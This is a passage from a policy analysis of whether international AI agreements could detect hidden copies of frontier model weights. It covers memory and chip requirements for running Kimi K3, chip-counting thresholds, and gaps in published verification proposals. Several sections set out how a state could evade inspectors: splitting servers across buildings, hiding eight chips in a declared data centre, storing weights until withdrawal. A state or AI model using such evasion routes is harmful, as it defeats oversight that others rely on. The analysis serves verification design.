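The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule deletes the entry for model weights from the list of controlled items. The new rule concentrates on chips, and exporters need a licence to supply advanced ones to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure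 of chip power, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The United States no longer has a standing export control on model weights as such. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that once developers have published weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A secret copy of a closed model poses much the same problem, though fewer people have it.

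### Where inspection has worked

| Item | Size of a useful holding | Copying | Signature | What the regime checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | A vial | Regrows in hours or days | None when sealed, genetic traces when sampled | Nothing routinely |
| Chemical weapons | Tonnes for an army, a small bottle for a murder | Impossible | Chemical residues, large depots | Declared stocks, their destruction, chemical plants |
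| Missiles and bombers | Tens of tonnes each | Impossible | Visible to satellites | Numbers deployed |
| Encryption software | Megabytes | Takes seconds | None | Licence applications |
| Weights of a frontier model | 0.6–10 TB | Takes minutes to hours | None in storage | Nothing routinely |

States have verified production sites, delivery systems and declared stocks far better than small hidden holdings. Weights are more like the small hidden holdings. Exceptions to this pattern help explain what makes inspection work.

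Large objects can still be hard to find. Biopreparat's plants were enormous, but they looked like pharmaceutical factories and foreigners had no right to enter them. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but a later US Air Force study could not confirm that they had destroyed any. States have also hidden missiles from treaty partners. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had dozens of Soviet SS-23s, a type that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1987 to eliminate. Moscow had handed them over before the agreement and had not mentioned them.

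UN inspectors have also uncovered a hidden biological weapons programme in Iraq. After the Gulf War, Iraq told them that it had done only a little defensive research. The inspectors asked foreign suppliers for their sales records and found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological weapons agents. The next month, after the official who had overseen its weapons programmes defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons.

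The inspectors had counted something that the programme needed in bulk and had to buy abroad, rather than finding the germs themselves. They also had unusually strong powers to demand documents and enter buildings, because Iraq had just lost a war. Training a frontier model also requires large purchases that inspectors might trace, but keeping a copy of one requires only a single drive.

Iraq later faced the opposite problem. It said it had destroyed its biological weapons in secret in 1991, but it had kept few records, so inspectors could not confirm how much was gone. The United States and Britain cited the unaccounted-for stocks among their reasons for invading in 2003. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found none and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed them when it said it had. A state that deleted every copy of a model would have the same difficulty proving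 it.

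## What it takes to run a hidden copy, and how AI agreements could use that

A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, and running Kimi K3 at a useful speed takes far more equipment than storing it. K3 fits on a memory card, but a laptop with 32 GB of RAM could hold only 2% of the model at a time. An inspector who cannot find a hidden copy may still find the hardware needed to run it, or limit how much of that hardware stays hidden.

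### Why the weights have to sit in fast memory

To produce a token, a computer has to read every active weight from memory. For the next token it has to read a full set again, because the circuits that do the arithmetic have room for only a tiny part of the model. Reading therefore limits the speed:

tokens per second ≤ bytes read per second ÷ bytes needed per token.

QuantTrio's compressed version of K3 uses about 2.5 bits for each weight in the routed experts. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, of which about 49 billion are in the 16 experts that the router picks in each layer. These take up 15 GB. QuantTrio left the other 55 billion at 16 bits, and they take up 111 GB. The computer therefore has to read 126 GB for each token when it generates text for one user.

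An accelerator's memory sits right beside its processor, with thousands of connections between them. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, can read 4.8 TB per second from its memory. The table gives the resulting speed limits for this version of K3, with rough figures for ordinary memory and SSDs.

| Where the weights are | Reading speed | Speed limit for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of eight H200 chips | 38 TB/s | 300 tokens per second |
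| Ordinary memory of a server with one processor | 0.5 TB/s | 4 tokens per second |
| A fast SSD | 0.01 TB/s | 1 token every 13 seconds |

Real speeds are lower. QuantTrio reports on its Hugging Face page about 57 tokens per second for one user on eight H200 chips, a fifth of the limit. The chips spend much of the remaining time exchanging intermediate results, which they have to do in every layer.

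Serving many users at once is more efficient, because the chips can read a weight once and use it for several users' tokens. With 64 simultaneous requests, QuantTrio measured 800 to 900 tokens per second in total, or about 13 per request. The gain is smaller than it would be for a model without experts, since different tokens go to different experts. If the router chose experts evenly, 64 tokens would need about 610 of the 896 experts in each layer, and the chips would read about 690 GB in total, or 11 GB per token.

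### How much memory K3 needs

The weights are only part of what has to fit:

memory needed = file size + working memory.

Most of the working memory is a record of the text in progress. For each token so far, some of the model's layers store numbers so that they don't have to be recalculated at every step. The record grows with the length of each text and the number of users. K3's record stays small because 69 of its 93 layers use a type of attention that stores a fixed-size summary instead.

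Eight H200 chips have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. QuantTrio's files take up 965 GB (899 GiB), which leaves 163 GB. That was enough for a text of about 729,000 tokens, so each token took at most 224 kilobytes. The same space could hold 64 conversations of about 11,000 tokens each.

The original K3, at 1.56 TB, does not fit on such a server. The next table shows how many Nvidia chips from each of three generations it takes to hold the weights alone.

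| Version of K3 | H100 (80 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.56 TB | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| QuantTrio, 965 GB | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| Unsloth's smallest, 594 GB | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Someone without enough accelerators can use ordinary memory. Unsloth says the smallest version needs 610 GB of accelerator and ordinary memory combined, and the original needs 1.6 TB. It suggests using either Nvidia's DGX Station desktop or an Apple Mac Studio linked to a second computer with 128 GB. The computer can read any part of the model that doesn't fit in memory from disk, but far more slowly.

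Unsloth gives speeds only for Nvidia's B200 chips, about 20 tokens per second for one user and more than 120 in total. QuantTrio got higher speeds from older chips, so speed depends on the software as well as the memory. The earlier table's limit of 4 tokens per second for ordinary memory is a calculation, and compressing the attention layers would raise it. GrEarl's version stores most of those layers at 4.5 bits, so it would have to read only about 47 GB per token, for a limit of about 11 tokens per second.

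K3 always reasons before it answers, so a response may run to 10,000 tokens, which takes 42 minutes at 4 tokens per second. That could be acceptable to someone with a few important questions, but it would be poorly suited to running a team of AI agents. An inspector would have trouble singling out such a machine because many businesses own similar ones to run databases.

### One server and a service for a million users

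A server with eight H200 chips is about 36 cm high, fits in a standard equipment rack and weighs about 130 kg. It draws up to 10 kW, or about 13 kW with cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. On that basis, a complete server with eight H200s might cost $300,000 to $400,000. Electricity to run it at full power for a year would cost about $12,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

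A service for a million users needs much more. If one user in 20 is waiting for text at the busiest time, the operator has to serve 50,000 requests at once, which takes about 780 servers at 64 requests each.

| | One server | Service for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chips | 8 | 6,250 |
| Requests at once | 64 | 50,000 |
| Space | 36 cm of one rack | About 200 racks |
| Power with cooling | 13 kW | 10 MW |
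| Cost of servers | $0.3–0.4 million | $230–310 million |

The single server could fit in almost any commercial building. It is loud and gives off a lot of heat, but a restaurant kitchen can use more electricity, and nobody would find the server from a satellite image or an electricity bill.

The large service would draw as much power as about 8,000 American homes. It would need electrical transformers, rows of cooling units and a regular staff, and someone would have to buy more than 6,000 advanced chips. Its users would also know about it, although a state could avoid that by using the same capacity to run 50,000 AI agents around the clock for the government.

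Even so, inspectors might not find it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing speed of one H100 (an H200 has more memory but about the same speed). They are unsure whether the services could find data centres with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The 6,250 chips fall between the first two sizes.

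Better software could also reduce the hardware the service needs. Commercial operators often spread a large mixture-of-experts model over 64 or more chips, so that each chip holds only a few experts and uses them for many people at once. If this let each chip serve ten times as many users, serving the million users would take about 625 chips and 1 MW of power.

The operator could also split the service between buildings. Training one model at many sites requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data, but servers that only run a model can each hold a complete copy and work alone. Seventy-eight buildings with ten servers each would provide the same capacity as one data centre with 780, and none would stand out. The operator would still have to buy all the chips, so inspectors would learn more from sales records than from satellite images.

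### The case for watching chips

Running a model at large scale takes specialised chips, which are expensive, can be physically counted, and can be made by only a few companies. According to Harack and colleagues, the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of those chips. Baker and colleagues rate chips as relatively specialised, with a relatively large physical footprint, whereas data and algorithms have a small one. So an agreement can accept that hidden copies may exist and limit what their owners can do with them by monitoring chips, much as inspectors watch enrichment plants as well as searching for uranium.

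How well this approach works depends on how many chips inspectors can account for. Harack and colleagues estimate that data centres will soon hold between millions and tens of millions of AI chips. If there were 10 million and inspectors accounted for 99.9% of them, the missing 10,000 could still run 1,250 copies of QuantTrio's K3, at eight chips each. To rule out even one copy, inspectors would have to account for all but seven chips. Counting chips can therefore limit secret use of a model but not eliminate it. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production would raise that limit.

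### What published proposals would catch

The recent proposals for verifying AI agreements do not depend on searching for hidden files. Besides guarding the sites that hold a model, Harack and colleagues suggest that data centres encrypt the weights with keys from both the host state and the inspecting state, so that a stolen or diverted copy would be useless until both states released their keys. Baker and colleagues mention a similar possibility in which only chips with built-in monitoring could decrypt a model. Neither guards nor encryption can do anything about an unencrypted copy made earlier.

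*Superintelligence Strategy* combines protecting weights with tracking chips, but mainly to keep both from terrorists and small hostile states. It expects the major powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Better security at a state's laboratories would not reassure a rival that suspected the state of keeping a secret copy, because a state has no reason to help protect weights from itself. Sabotage also requires a known target, such as a large data centre, so it would not work against a single server in an unknown building.

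Baker and colleagues include detecting undeclared data centres as one of four parts of verification. Inspectors would combine satellite images, financial audits and information from suppliers with visits to suspicious sites, and staff could report violations. But the analysis covers uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months and largely leaves out smaller uses, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

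A hidden copy could also run inside a declared data centre. If the centre has 100,000 chips, eight chips are less than a hundredth of a percent. Baker and colleagues expect power meters and similar sensors to miss such small uses, which would fall within their margin of error. Interviews and whistleblowers might not help much, because few people would need to know about the copy. Monitoring inside the chips or on the cables between them could work better. Harack and colleagues suggest allowing monitored hardware to run only models whose fingerprints inspectors recognise. That would keep hidden copies out of declared data centres, but would not reveal what runs on chips outside the system.

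The proposal that goes furthest towards covering small sites comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Their draft agreement aims to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Members would have 120 days to move all such groups into declared sites and register them, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

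QuantTrio's K3 would stay under both limits, because its eight H200 chips count as 8 H100-equivalents and have 1,128 GB of memory. The original K3 would exceed the memory limit, because its weights alone take up more than 1,280 GB. Two H200 servers in the same building would also exceed the memory limit, and the draft forbids owners to split up chips to avoid monitoring. But that rule would do little to deter a state that already intended to hide a copy.

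This gap follows from the purpose of the limits. Scher and colleagues chose them to prevent secret training and to spare hobbyists, and the draft lets people keep using existing AI models. They calculate that a training run of 10^24 operations would take two years on 16 H100s, and mention that the computing limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. If the memory limit fell in proportion, to 640 GB, it would cover the H200 server. But eight H100s have exactly 640 GB and could still run Unsloth's smallest version of K3. The memory limit matters more than the computing limit for finding hidden copies, but compression can weaken it.

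### When a few servers are enough

The most serious weakness of watching chips is that some dangerous uses take very little computing. Harack and colleagues warn that even a relatively small amount of use might help someone create a biological or cyber weapon. One server running 64 requests at once, at about 850 tokens per second in total, produces about 27 billion tokens a year. If finding a serious flaw in widely used software took 100 million tokens, that server could find about 270 in a year.

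Part of the answer is that agreements between states mostly concern advantages that one state could gain over another. A government that wants a biological weapon can already hire specialists, as the Soviet Union did by the thousand, so advice from a hidden copy may change little for it. That advice could matter much more to a small group without specialists. But keeping weights from small groups is a task for security at laboratories and data centres, and governments and developers share an interest in preventing theft there. This answer is weaker for cyberattacks, because even a state with many skilled hackers could use a constant supply of new software flaws, and 64 agents working around the clock might find more than its staff could.

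Other harms do depend on scale:

- **Replacing workers.** A server that runs 64 agents cannot do the work of a ministry, still less an industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects a country's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them.
- **Speeding up AI research.** A hidden model could suggest experiments, but researchers would need large numbers of chips to carry them out.
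- **Watching a population.** Suppose a state wanted K3 to read 2,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people. Reading is faster than writing because the chips can process many tokens of a text together. At 40% of the H200's peak speed, the state would need about 150 servers, or 1,200 chips.
- **Training a successor.** The full training state for a model of K3's size takes about 44 TB, which would fill more than 300 H200 chips. The owner of one server could train a small add-on for the model, but not retrain the whole thing.

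Mass surveillance would need about 1,200 chips, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that intelligence services could find a data centre of about that size. A state could reduce the number by using a smaller model to pick out the messages worth reading. Limits on hidden chips therefore protect much better against an AI workforce or a secret training programme than against mass surveillance.

### Smaller files and better chips

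A given model also needs less hardware over time. The original K3 would fill the memory of 20 H100 chips. Three of the newer B300 chips are enough for the version with Unsloth's strongest compression, although that version performs worse. Owners will also sell or discard older chips as they upgrade, and a hidden server does not need the latest hardware. Scher and colleagues would treat discarded chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

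Treaty members can respond by lowering the limits, but only up to a point. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep up, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than two after the second. Inspectors would soon be looking for individual computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is one reason they also want to restrict research into better AI methods.

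Baker and colleagues define large-scale use in terms of thousands of the leading chips of the time. Their threshold rises as chips improve, because they do not want inspectors to end up monitoring consumer hardware. A rising threshold is sensible if only the newest and largest models are dangerous, but models that are dangerous today will remain so, and it would allow more and more secret copies of them.

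Even as chips improve, the newest model may always need more than one server if developers keep building larger models. But if an agreement froze development while chips kept improving, a hidden copy of the newest model might eventually run on a single server.

### Storing weights until an agreement ends

A state could also obey every rule about chips and keep a forbidden model's weights in a safe. It would gain nothing from the model while the agreement lasted, but on the day it withdrew, it could load the weights onto data centres it had been using for permitted work.

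Nuclear agreements face a similar problem. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, which gave other governments time to respond, although they did not stop it. Stored weights would leave much less time. Training a new model with 10^26 operations would take a state about 29 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed, after months of preparation. With a finished model on a drive, the state could start the first servers within an hour and copy the weights to the rest over the data centre's own network, probably within a day.

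Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips in use makes it easier to break out of an agreement quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them, they note, might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against this so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, and they expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough. However, they are concerned with a state that begins training a superintelligence. A state that already had the weights would not need to train one, so other governments could not count on weeks of warning.

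One remedy is to make the chips harder to take back. Scher and colleagues point out that if a state has gathered its chips at declared sites, other governments know where they are and could disable them. But attacking another country's data centres could start a war, so the threat may not be credible. Harack and colleagues discuss a less violent option, chips that run only with a valid licence. If another state or a joint body issued the licences, the chips could stop working when a member left. Governments would hesitate, though, to let a rival switch off computers that their hospitals and armies depended on. Scher and colleagues expect ideal versions of on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop.

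How much a hidden copy matters also depends on which models other states have. If an agreement lets every member keep running the best existing models at monitored sites, a secret copy of one of those models gives its owner privacy but not a more capable AI. Members would all start from the same position if the agreement collapsed. The danger comes from a model that only one side has, such as an unreleased one that its developer finished shortly before the agreement.

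The more fundamental remedy is to prevent anyone from training models worth hiding. Harack and colleagues prefer rules on how developers create models to rules on how people use them, because creation is easier to verify. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. For models that already exist, they would ban further training of more than 10^23 operations. They argue that development has to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model exists, an agreement would also have to control how people run models, which would require more invasive inspections.

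Limits on training deal with hidden copies better than searches do, because a model that was never trained can't be hidden. However, under the draft, inspectors could demand checkpoints from monitored training runs, including the final model, and each one they received would be another copy to guard. Ordinary developers would also have to give up much larger models that might have been useful and safe.

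Most importantly, the limits do not apply to models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many were open-weight models, and the draft has no provisions to stop people from using them. Closed models have continued to improve since then. A government that joined such an agreement now would have to assume that its rivals could keep every model they had finished before the inspectors arrived.
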